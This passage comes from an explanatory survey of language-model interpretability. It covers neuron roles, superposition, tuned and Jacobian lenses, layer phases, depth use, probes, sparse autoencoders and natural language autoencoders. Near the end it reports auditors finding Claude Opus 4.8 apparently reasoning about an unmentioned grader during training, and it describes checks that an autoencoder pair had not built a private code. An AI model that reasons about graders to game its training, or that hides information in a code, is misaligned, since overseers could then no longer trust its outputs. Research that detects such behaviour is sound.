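| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These numbers are consistent with the claim that most neurons have one main job. But even with a perfect description of every neuron's job, a full account of one prediction by the largest Gemma model might involve 286,000 neurons.

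This is far more than the 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues needed, mainly because the test here is stricter. Their circuit for verb agreement has to preserve only one gap between two logits, and the other neurons keep their average activations. Here the model has to predict ordinary text almost as well as before, with the other neurons set to zero. Arora and colleagues also ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the output, while the researchers here ranked them by the strength of their activation. A better ranking might lower the counts.

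The figure for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also depends on which neurons are counted. Tigges and colleagues kept every neuron in the shared expert. According to inneratom-ai, their method keeps 7.8% of the active neurons in the chosen experts, but about 18% when the shared expert is included. If all the active neurons are ranked together, the model needs 12% of them, which is still well below the 21.5% for the largest Gemma 3 model.

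Mixture-of-experts models may have neurons that are unusually easy to interpret. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, which covers twelve models, Herbst, Lee and Wermter (2026) compared expert neurons with those in ordinary MLPs by training classifiers that could use only a few neurons at a time. If a few neurons are enough to detect a property, the information is not spread thinly over the layer. Expert neurons were consistently less polysemantic, and the difference grew when models used a smaller share of their experts for each token. Herbst, Lee and Wermter also generated and checked plain-language descriptions of hundreds of whole experts.

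However, the router may explain part of this selectivity. It sends each expert only some of the tokens, and a neuron can look selective simply because it never receives the rest. inneratom-ai tested this in two mixture-of-experts models by sorting the same tokens into groups with k-means, a standard method for clustering similar vectors, instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective within these groups as within the router's. Much of the apparent cleanness in those two models therefore came from sorting the tokens.

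It isn't clear whether this applies to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity. The router is also part of the model, so the role of a neuron in an expert is limited to the tokens the router sends there. This sorting matters more for the general claim about neural networks, because dense models have no router to limit which tokens their neurons receive.

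### Superposition in the stream but not in the neurons

Clean neurons don't rule out superposition elsewhere. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that models use something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. This applies to models that use nearly all their capacity, since a model with capacity to spare wouldn't need superposition anywhere.

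One reason is that the stream needs much more compression, because the neurons and attention heads of every layer write to it.

Another reason is noise. A neuron devoted to one feature can remove much of the interference from overlapping features in the stream by keeping its gate closed until the dot product is large. If every neuron also served several features, the neurons would add interference of their own. Linsefors expects the total to be too much, and thinks the extra machinery needed to correct the errors would probably outweigh the gain from sharing neurons. The post also cites a method from Goodfire, where Cammarata and Tigges work, that splits a model's weights into separate parts. It found fewer active parts in the MLPs than neurons, whereas one would expect more under superposition.

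This dispute is factual but hard to settle without a list of the features a model uses. Linsefors argues mostly from efficiency, and training doesn't always find the most efficient solution. Training did produce superposition in the toy models from 2022, but those models stored features in a narrow vector, so they resemble the residual stream more than they resemble an MLP with more neurons than the stream has dimensions.

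Superposition in the stream would still make neurons harder to understand, because it affects the connections between them. The direct effect of one neuron on a later one depends on the dot product between the first neuron's output vector and the second's input weights. With superposition, this dot product is rarely exactly zero, even for unrelated neurons.

Researchers at Anthropic measured such accidental connections in a one-layer model with 2.9 million weights and a residual stream of 256 numbers. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) calls them interference weights. In its example, the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model correctly predicts "E" after "IN". But the strongest direct connection from "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This connection makes the prediction worse whenever it affects the output, though other parts of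 the model usually outweigh it.

To study these connections, the researchers wrote out a separate weight for every pair of units, about 331 million in all. Removing the 70% with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.1. Helpful and harmful connections occurred at every size, so a weight's size was a poor guide to whether it mattered. The helpful connections still outnumbered the original model's weights, so there were many left to read even without the interference.

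A description of a neuron based only on its weights can therefore include connections that never matter on real text. Tracing forward passes, as both Arora and colleagues and Tigges and colleagues did, avoids much of this problem, but the resulting description depends on the texts the researchers chose.

The interference study fits Linsefors's view of the residual stream but differs on the neurons. It treats them as polysemantic and replaces them with features from a second network before measuring any connections, so it doesn't test whether each neuron has a single role, even in this tiny model.

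## How does the vector change from the first layer to the last?

Every head and neuron adds to the residual stream, but only the vector from the last layer goes to the unembedding. Researchers follow a prediction as it forms by also turning the vectors from earlier layers into scores over the vocabulary, using a map called a lens.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens, which dates from 2020, treats a middle layer as if it were the last. It takes the vector h after that layer and applies the model's own final steps:

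logit lens(h) = unembed(norm(h))

This gives the scores the model would produce if all later layers added zero. In GPT-2, these scores move fairly steadily towards the final ones. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that the method works badly in several other models. On one passage, it produced no sensible predictions from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token in more than half the layers was often the input token.

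Their tuned lens first applies an affine map, which multiplies the vector by a matrix T and adds a vector b:

tuned lens(h) = unembed(norm(T h + b))

Each layer has its own T and b. The researchers leave the model unchanged and train T and b until the lens's probabilities match the model's final probabilities as closely as possible. In Llama 3.1 8B, each layer's T would have about 17 million weights, compared with 525 million for a new unembedding.

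The two lenses disagree most in early layers, partly because the updates from the many remaining layers don't average to zero. Suppose the unembedding columns for tokens A and B are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the vector after an early layer is (3, 2), and the later layers add about (−2, 0) whatever the text. The logit lens favours A at the early layer, but the final vector is about (1, 2), which favours B. Setting b to (−2, 0) corrects this.

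The lenses also disagree because the same information can lie along different directions in different layers, which Belrose and colleagues call representational drift. If an early layer keeps the evidence for A in the second coordinate and later layers move it to the first, the logit lens counts the early layer's evidence for A as evidence for B. A matrix T that swaps the coordinates corrects this too. In Pythia 12B, layers that were further apart had less similar patterns of variation in their vectors.

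In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the average probabilities that the logit lens gave to tokens differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits. At a gap of 4 bits, the lens typically gives a token a sixteenth of the probability that the model gives it. By the same measure, Pythia 160M and the far larger Pythia 12B differ by 0.0068 bits.

Because the tuned lens is trained, it can also make predictions that the model hasn't made yet, for example by learning to turn the embedding of "Barack" into "Obama". Belrose and colleagues therefore checked whether the lens relies on the same information as the model. They found the directions that most affected the lens's output and removed them from the model's vectors. Removing these directions also tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output.

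### Three phases in eight models

Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, used tuned lenses to find where in the vector information about the next token lies. They trained a lens for every layer of eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion weights, using 226 million tokens of text.

If a layer's vectors were already in the form the unembedding needs, T would leave them unchanged. The researchers therefore found the directions in which T differs most from a matrix that changes nothing. They then measured how much these directions overlap from one layer to the next, on a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (the same). In all eight models, the overlap rose over the early layers, stayed high through the middle and fell towards the end. The points where the overlap levels off and where it starts to fall divide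 the model into three phases.

| Phase | Average share of the layers | Final token is the tuned lens's top token | Final token is the logit lens's top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% of positions, rising to 35% | about 1% |
| 2 | 59% | rises to about 56% | 3–10% |
| 3 | 21% | keeps rising | 30–50% |

The figures for the first phase come from the paper's abstract. In the paper's detailed results, the share is 28–33% after the first layer, so the rise within this phase may be smaller than it appears in the table. After that layer, the final token was among the lens's top five about twice as often as it ranked first.

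During the first phase, the vectors spread over more and more dimensions. Lombardo and colleagues believe that the layers are adding a set of candidate tokens in superposition, which the logit lens can't read. In the second phase, the spread stays about the same while one candidate pulls ahead of the others. In the third, the layers' outputs become up to ten times longer and concentrate on fewer directions. This turns the leading candidate into a form that the unembedding can read. The MLPs contribute more to this conversion than attention does.

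In deeper models, most of the extra layers go to the second phase. For every ten layers added in the Qwen2.5 family, the second phase grew by about nine layers, the first by one and the third by none. In OLMo2, the second phase grew by about six, the first by three and the third by one. On this account, the extra layers mostly help the model choose between candidates it already has.

The evidence is correlational, since the researchers didn't change any activations to test what each phase does. Their method is also designed to place one boundary in each half of the model. The tuned lens's accuracy rises smoothly across both boundaries, so they mark changes in how the vector stores the prediction rather than sudden improvements in the prediction. The accuracy after layer 1 is less surprising given that many tokens are easy to guess from the token just before them.

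### Four stages

An earlier proposal divides the layers by what they do. Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, studied five model families with up to 6.9 billion weights and suggested four stages:

1. Detokenization: the first layers join tokens into words and names. Attention heads in these layers attend mostly to nearby tokens.
2. Feature engineering: the next layers work out properties of the text. For instance, a classifier that tells whether "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences gets better up to the middle of the model and then worse.
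3. Prediction ensembling: from about the middle, many neurons together raise the logits of likely tokens. Such neurons are most common about 85% of the way through.
4. Residual sharpening: in the last layers, neurons that lower the logits of particular tokens outnumber those that raise them, and the MLP outputs grow longer.

To test whether neurons work together in the later stages, the researchers trained classifiers to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing". Classifiers that used a group of neurons did better than those that used a single neuron, and sometimes better than the model's own top prediction.

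The last stage resembles Lombardo and colleagues' third phase, which also has long MLP outputs. The accounts differ on the middle of the model. Lad and colleagues used the logit lens and saw little progress towards the next token during feature engineering, so they concluded that the model had built features but was not yet using them for prediction. In the Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models, the logit lens gave the final token at no more than 10% of positions in the long middle phase, while the tuned lens gave it at up to 56%. Much of the apparent delay may therefore come from the choice of lens.

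Both accounts average over many tokens, and Lad and colleagues point out that this can hide differences between kinds of token. For example, the second token of a familiar name may need almost no processing after the first stage.

### How a model recalls a fact

Take the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", which a model should continue with "Seattle". The usual account has three steps:

1. The early layers combine the tokens of the name into one representation at the name's last token.
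2. MLPs up to the middle layers add attributes of the Space Needle at that same position, such as its city.
3. Attention heads in later layers copy the city to the last position, where it raises the logit of "Seattle".

The causal mask prevents the column above "Needle" from depending on the later words "is in the city of", so the model has to add attributes there without information about which one it will need. The request for a city affects only the third step, through the queries at the last position.

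*From Tokens to Words* (2024) concludes that the first step, assembling words from their pieces, is a core process in language models. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, used patching to trace this process in Llama2-7B and found that it happens mostly in layer 1. Attention heads bring information from the earlier pieces of a word to its last piece, sometimes relaying it through the pieces in between. The MLP then combines this information with the last piece's embedding. A classifier given only early activations ranked a successfully assembled word above a failed one 94% to 97% of the time.

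The second and third steps come from two older studies. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng and colleagues (2022) had GPT-2 XL complete statements of fact, then ran it again with random noise added to the embeddings of the subject's name, so that it no longer gave the correct answer. They then copied single activations from the first run into the second to see which ones restored the answer. The strongest effects came from MLP outputs in the middle layers at the name's last token and attention outputs in late layers at the prompt's last token.

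Geva and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, blocked attention between chosen positions to see when information moves between them. They found that the vector at the last token of the subject's name came to contain many of the subject's attributes, and that attention heads then extracted the one needed to complete the prompt.

Later work has corrected some conclusions that people drew from these experiments. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) found that the effect of restoring a layer's activation is a poor guide to which layer's weights to edit to change a fact. An activation can be important for carrying a fact even if the weights that produced the fact are elsewhere. Usually, several neurons for related concepts together favour the right token, rather than a single neuron storing the fact.

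Recall also competes with other processes. If the prompt first states that the Space Needle is in Rome, the model can either recall "Seattle" or copy "Rome". Bau Lab's course page *Transformer Stages* describes a study of such conflicts. The study found that different parts of the model support the two answers and that the context affects which one the model gives.

Models may also finish moving information between tokens by the middle layers. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) replaced the vector at one prompt token with an uninformative average, one layer at a time. In Llama 3.1 8B, this changed the answer to an arithmetic problem when done in the first half of the layers but had hardly any effect in the second half. By the middle, the other positions had already received the information they used from that token. Results for a question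 that required two facts were less clear, but replacing the vector in the second half again had little effect.

### Do models need all their layers?

If the second half of a model no longer gathers information from the prompt, it might do little useful work, and one way to test this is to remove layers. Lad and colleagues deleted single layers from GPT-2 and Pythia models, or swapped two neighbouring ones, without any retraining. The models still gave the same top token 72–95% of the time, although deleting the first layer ruined every model's predictions. Swapping two middle layers did less damage than deleting one, which suggests that their order matters less than their presence.

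In *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) deleted one layer at a time from DeepSeek-7B, Qwen3-8B and LLaMA2-13B. Deleting a layer after the 18th usually had little effect on the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The late layers mattered most in BERT-Large, an older model that normalises the stream after each addition instead of normalising a copy beforehand. The researchers then trained two models with 130 million weights each that differed only in where they normalise, and found the same contrast.

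Late layers pass on their input almost unchanged, and one proposed explanation is that the residual-stream vector grows longer with depth. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a short derivation of this growth. If each of L layers adds an independent random vector of length 1, the squared lengths add up to about L, so the sum has a typical length of √L. After 64 layers the length is about 8, and the next layer would need an output of about that length to overwrite what is there. Each block also reads a normalised copy of the stream, so a change of fixed size in such a long vector barely affects the block's output.

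Csordás and colleagues tested what the late layers do by running Llama 3.1 70B on ten school mathematics problems and skipping one layer at a time. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on what the layers above it added, but it changed the next-token probabilities about as much as skipping an earlier layer. The researchers conclude that the late layers refine the next-token probabilities and don't compute results that later layers build on.

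The researchers also skipped layers only at earlier tokens and measured the effect at later ones. Skipping layers in the second half of the model had almost no effect, except for a few at the very top. The architecture partly explains this, because a layer can affect later positions only through the attention heads above it, and a layer near the top has few of those. But that alone would produce a gradual decline, and the researchers found a sharp drop near the middle.

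If models used depth to work through problems step by step, they should rely more on late layers for harder problems. Csordás and colleagues found no such shift, either for questions that chain several facts or for harder mathematics problems, though they tested only 20 examples per difficulty level. Small models that they trained from scratch on mathematics did use more layers for later steps of a calculation. Claude 3.5 Haiku also took two dependent steps in one forward pass, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. Transformers can therefore use depth this way, even if ordinary training doesn't usually lead them to.

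Csordás and colleagues also trained linear maps to predict the activations of Qwen2.5 14B from those of the 1.5B model. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, as if the larger model were a stretched version of the smaller one. This differs slightly from Lombardo and colleagues' finding that the middle phase accounts for most of the added length. If the first phase ended at layer 6 of the smaller model's 28, uniform stretching would put its end at about layer 10 of the larger model's 48, while the growth rate Lombardo and colleagues measured would put it at about layer 8. A difference that small would be easy to miss in a comparison of whole models.

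### Can training make better use of depth?

The underuse of depth seems to occur in more than one kind of model. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found it across Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, including versions trained to follow instructions and to reason at length. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) varied only the number of layers, from 12 to 32, and found that the layers of deeper models were less effective and more redundant.

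Even so, a layer that is easy to remove can still be useful. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) finds that the part of the loss caused by limited depth falls in inverse proportion to the number of layers, probably because many similar layers average out one another's errors. If that part is 0.2 in a 32-layer model, doubling the layers would reduce it to 0.1. Deleting one of these similar layers does little harm, just as removing one measurement from an average of thirty barely changes the result. Each extra layer helps less as the model gets deeper.

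Sun, Song and colleagues proposed a remedy called LayerNorm Scaling, which divides the normalised input to layer l by √l, so by 4 at layer 16. This slows the growth of the stream, which makes later additions larger relative to it. Their models, with 130 million to 7 billion weights, reached a lower loss with this change than without it.

The lower loss that Sun, Song and colleagues measured with LayerNorm Scaling may not come from greater use of late layers. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that LayerNorm Scaling didn't make models use their late layers more by any of three measures, and that it concentrated computation in earlier layers. Starting with a shallow model and adding layers during training did increase the use of depth.

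*LayerRoPE* (2026) tested much deeper networks, with up to 512 layers. Models with LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers. The paper's own method, which widens the residual stream instead of damping it, gave the lowest loss at every depth. Ordinary models kept improving up to 256 layers, which is evidence against the idea that their late layers are useless.

### Why middle layers often give the best representations

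People also use activations for tasks besides generating text. A search engine, for instance, can turn documents into vectors and look for those closest to the vector for the user's question. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, found that a layer nearer the middle usually provides better vectors for such tasks than the final layer. They tested every layer of several models, including Pythia and Llama 3, on 32 tasks such as classifying and grouping texts. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one, and the average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%.

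The best layer tended to be near the middle across quite different models. Chance wouldn't explain that pattern, though with dozens of layers to choose from, one will often beat the last layer by chance.

The last vector probably represents some features of the text less clearly because it has to predict one token. After "The film was dull and far too", the model needs to favour "long", and it no longer needs to represent the reviewer's opinion of the film as clearly. This fits the finding that late layers refine the current prediction, and may also explain why researchers usually find the clearest linear representations in the middle of a model.

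Skean and colleagues also propose that middle layers compress the text, keeping its meaning and discarding small details. They measured how evenly the vectors for one prompt spread over different directions, and found that this spread fell in the middle layers of models that generate text from left to right. Massive activations may account for part of the fall, because the first token's very long vector can dominate the measure.

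In *StructLens*, Sakajo, Hudi and colleagues (2026) linked each token to the earlier token with the most similar vector and found another change at mid-depth. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, unbroken groups of linked neighbouring tokens became more common up to about the middle layers, then less common. Shuffling the input tokens made these groups rarer, so they depend on the natural order of the text and not only on which positions are close together.

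## How can an activation be read, and how can the reading be checked?

An activation is a long list of numbers without labels, so reading it requires translating it into something else. The logit lens and the tuned lens translate it into next-token scores. Four other kinds of method are meant to read more than the next token. A probe tests for one property the researcher has picked. A sparse autoencoder splits the activation into learned features, the Jacobian lens lists words the model may write now or later, and a natural language autoencoder describes the activation in sentences.

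### Probes and control tasks

The simplest probe computes

p = sigmoid(w · h + b),

where h is the activation, w is a vector of the same length, b is a number, and p is the estimated probability that the property is present. To build a probe for Spanish, a researcher runs the model on Spanish texts and other texts, records an activation for each, and adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for the Spanish ones and close to 0 for the rest. With w = (2, −1) and b = −1, for example, the activation (2, 1) gives sigmoid(2), or 0.88. A cheaper version skips this training and uses the average activation for Spanish minus the average for the other texts as w.

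A probe on a vector of 4,096 numbers can fit any yes-or-no labelling of up to 4,097 activations, even one chosen by coin flips, unless the activations happen to line up in some special way. Accuracy on the training examples therefore means little, so researchers test probes on held-out examples.

Held-out accuracy can mislead too, as Hewitt and Liang (2019) showed in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. A probe for parts of speech could use the activation only to identify the word, then rely on having memorised that "cat" is a noun and "sing" is a verb. New sentences mostly contain familiar words, so the probe would do well on them even if the model didn't represent parts of speech.

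To measure this, Hewitt and Liang gave each word a fixed random label, such as 7 for "cat" and 31 for "sing", and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. Training would not have led the model to represent random labels, so accuracy on this control task shows how well the probe can memorise. They define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe with 97% accuracy on parts of speech and 90% on the control task would have a selectivity of only 7 percentage points.

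Popular probes were not selective on ELMo, a 2018 language model. Probes on its first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second, but much less selective. Accuracy alone therefore couldn't show which layer represents parts of speech better.

The labelled texts may also differ in more than the intended property. If most of the Spanish texts are about football, the probe may partly detect football. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on Hugging Face, gives a similar warning about directions computed from contrasting examples. Even a good probe shows only that the information is in the activation, not that the model uses it, as with the rhymes in Llama 3.1 70B.

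### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only what the researcher thought to look for, while a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. Researchers assume that each activation is a sum of a few directions from a much longer list, as in superposition, and train the SAE to learn that list.

The encoder computes a strength for each of n features, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from these strengths:

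f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training minimises

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ).

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many features, and λ sets the balance between them. For one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, an SAE with 65,536 features, 16 times the model's width, has about 537 million weights in its two matrices.

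The penalty also distorts the strengths. Suppose an activation consists of 5 units of a single feature's direction, and λ is 1. The loss is (5 − f)² + f, which is lowest at f = 4.5, so the SAE understates the feature by half a unit. A feature with a true strength below 0.5 gets a strength of zero. Newer designs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping a fixed number of the strongest features.

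The learned features often seem to match recognizable concepts. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic trained an SAE with 34 million features on activations from Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English and other languages, and to pictures of it. Typically fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

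Someone still has to name each feature, usually from the texts that activate it most, and a plausible name is only weak evidence that the model learned the concept. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Transformers with random weights (*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*) and found that automated scores for how well the features could be explained were similar to those for trained models. Some of what looks like a concept the model learned can therefore come from patterns in the text.

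SAEs have also done badly against simpler tools. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes on SAE features with ordinary probes on 113 datasets. Some tests used conditions in which cleaner features ought to help, such as few examples, wrong labels, or test texts unlike the training texts. Probes on SAE features did better on some datasets, but adding them to a collection of ordinary methods brought no consistent gain.

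The same year, a Google DeepMind team tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests (*Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*). An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on kinds of request it had not been trained on. Probes limited to a few SAE features did clearly worse on those unfamiliar requests. The team then lowered the priority of SAE research. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found that the difference between two averages also detected concepts better than SAEs did.

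One reason is that the feature strengths are computed from the activation, so they contain no information that the activation lacks, and they lose whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. A probe on the raw activation can use all the information in it. These tests favour probes, though, because the researchers already knew which property they wanted each time. SAEs may still be useful for finding properties that nobody has thought of.

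### The Jacobian lens

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a lens based on cause and effect. It identifies which words the model would become more likely to write if an activation changed slightly.

Take the residual-stream vector h after some layer, at position t. Adding a small vector δ to h changes the final vector at position t′, which is t or any later position, by approximately Jδ. The matrix J is called the Jacobian. Its entry in row i and column j is the change in the final vector's i-th number per unit of change in the j-th number of h. J differs from prompt to prompt, because the later layers respond differently to different texts. Gurnee and colleagues therefore averaged it over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, and over all pairs of positions:

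J̄ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), for t′ ≥ t

The lens multiplies the activation by this average and applies the model's own final steps:

Jacobian lens(h) = unembed(norm(J̄ h))

If J̄ left every vector unchanged, this would be the logit lens.

For example, suppose the layers after h contain a single neuron, which adds (0, 2) times the first entry of h when that entry is positive. Raising the first entry by 0.01 then changes the final vector by (0.01, 0.02) on texts where the entry is positive and by (0.01, 0) on the others. If both cases are equally common, the average change is (0.01, 0.01). Raising the second entry by 0.01 always changes the final vector by (0, 0.01). For the activation (1, 0), with unembedding columns (1, 0) for token A and (0, 1) for token B, the logit lens gives A the higher logit. The Jacobian lens turns the activation into (1, 1), so it also gives weight to B,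 which later layers often add. The true final vector is (1, 2), so the Jacobian lens underestimates B on this text because it uses an average over texts.

Leaving out normalisation, a token y with unembedding column γ(y) gets the score γ(y) · (J̄ h), which equals (J̄ᵀ γ(y)) · h. Each token therefore has one fixed lens vector per layer, J̄ᵀ γ(y), which works like a probe that needs no labelled examples. Researchers can also add these vectors to an activation or remove them from it.

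The lens includes later positions because a model often computes information at one position and uses it at a later one. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gives the example of the name "Michael Jordan" in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). By the end of the name, the model has already retrieved "basketball", which is unlikely to be the next word but likely to appear later. Versions of the lens that used only the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens.

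### What the Jacobian lens found

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the readings were mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Between about 38% and 92% of the way through the layers, they often listed concepts that were in neither the prompt nor the output. In the last few layers, they turned into the next token. When Claude Opus 4.5 computed (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens's top reading was 21, then 42 at a later layer, and the answer, 49, only near the end.

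Gurnee and colleagues compared the Jacobian lens, the logit lens and the tuned lens on six sets of prompts, each prompt with a known intermediate step that the model never writes down. The Jacobian lens found the step most often in every set, though its lead over the logit lens was modest in two of them. The tuned lens found it least often, since it tends to show the final answer instead. But the Jacobian lens was the worst at predicting the next token.

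*J-Space* reports a small reproduction on Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model with 34 layers. After "the animal that spins webs has", the Jacobian lens ranked "spiders" first in layers 22 to 24. The logit lens didn't show "spider" among its top tokens until after layer 26.

To test whether the model uses these concepts, the researchers measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" vectors an activation contained, then exchanged the two amounts and left the rest of the activation unchanged. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", this changed Claude's answer from 8 to 6. On 50 such two-step questions, swapping in a randomly chosen alternative produced that alternative's answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

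A lens vector captures only part of how a model represents a concept. To measure this part, the researchers recorded Sonnet's activation just before it answered "Tell me about" some concept, then subtracted the average over 100 other concepts to get a concept vector. They approximated this vector with the best-fitting sum of 16 lens vectors, using only positive weights. The sum, which is the verbalizable part of the concept vector, typically accounted for only 6–7% of its variance.

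Next, they asked Sonnet to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. At every token position, they replaced its chosen item with another, using either the lens vectors themselves or part of the concept vectors.

| What the researchers swapped | New item among the top five answers |
|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 88% |
| Verbalizable part of the concept vectors | 59% |
| Remainder | 5% |
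| Remainder, with the lens amounts held at their original values | 0% |

The last row suggests that even the small effect of the remainder came from later layers turning it back into the verbalizable form. However, the researchers scaled all the swaps to the same size. The part with 6.5% of the variance has about a quarter of the whole vector's length, so scaling enlarged it about four times relative to the remainder. The test therefore shows which directions have more effect per unit of length, but not how much each part contributes at its natural size.

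Vectors chosen for their effect on later words can also be expected to affect what the model names. The two-step questions are a harder test, because the model never writes the intermediate concept. For these questions, the researchers built a direction for each concept by averaging activations, without the lens, and split it in the same way. Swapping the verbalizable part changed the answer in 61% of cases, while swapping the remainder, which held most of the variance, changed it in 28%. So most of a direction found by averaging can have little effect on the answer.

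### What the lens misses

The lens can show a concept that the model isn't using. When Sonnet was given a Spanish passage, the lens readings included "Spanish" whether the task was to continue the passage or to name an author who wrote in that language. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" in the activations changed the author Sonnet named from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but Sonnet still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

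The lens can also miss information that the model uses, so an empty reading is poor evidence that the information is absent. When Sonnet continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines in the right places, so it must have kept track of their length. Yet the lens showed no numbers. They appeared only when the researchers asked for the length or for something derived from it.

Each lens vector belongs to one token, so the lens can list "prompt" and "injection" but has no entry for a concept such as "prompt injection". Gurnee and colleagues add that a list such as "spider", "legs", "eight" doesn't show how the three are related, and that they can't make sense of some readings. They can't tell whether the early layers lack such concepts or the lens fails to read them.

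Nanda is convinced by the main results but expects the lens to miss important things and to produce many false positives. Averaging over ordinary text is a crude way to find a direction, and Nanda expects the errors to matter more for editing than for reading. Nanda's group built the lens for Qwen3.6 27B from only 25 prompts. The group reproduced the results for concepts in other languages and for misspelled words but not those for poetry and arithmetic, perhaps because it made mistakes or because Qwen is a weaker model.

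*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) likewise found the Jacobian lens more useful for reading than for editing in Minerva-7B, a small open model. It used 25 prompts on which the model withheld a word it could have given. At 61–94% of the model's depth, the Jacobian lens found the word in all 25 cases and the logit lens in 21. In the first third of the layers, the Jacobian lens found 14 and the logit lens 12. Each found words there that the other missed, which the paper interprets as a sign of noise.

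Two mathematical studies examine why the average works. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) found that, in open models, the lens's main directions had more consistent effects across positions and contexts than random directions did. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) found that the largest entries of the Jacobian come from nearby positions and from a few particular tokens. It treats the other entries as noise and proposes leaving them out of the average.

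### Descriptions in words

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in text rather than single tokens. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues train two copies of the model they want to read. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of one token's embedding and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the pair for keeping the squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations small.

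The quality measure is the share of variance explained:

1 − (error of the reconstruction) / (error of always guessing the average activation)

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstruction gives 0.15, the score is 0.7.

This reward doesn't require the text to be readable, and in some early experiments the descriptions turned into gibberish while the reconstruction kept improving. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of ordinary texts, which gave a score of 0.3–0.4. They also penalised the verbalizer for drifting from its starting point. Further training raised the score to 0.6–0.8 for three Claude models.

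The pair could still have developed a private code. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

On five tests with known answers, the descriptions became more informative during training, although some gains were small. For example, accuracy on a classification test rose from 83% to 86% for Claude Opus 4.6. The descriptions also helped researchers investigate why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. They mentioned Russian long before the reply began, which suggested that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker. The researchers then found faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left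 the answer in the original language.

According to *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors now commonly use NLAs to examine models before release. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, they found cases where the model seemed to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor its answer mentioned.

### Invented details

The descriptions contain many false statements. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model check such claims against the text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. The share of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

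The reconstructor can help spot invented claims, since removing a true claim from a description usually harms the reconstruction more than removing a false one. But the difference is too noisy to determine whether a single claim is true.

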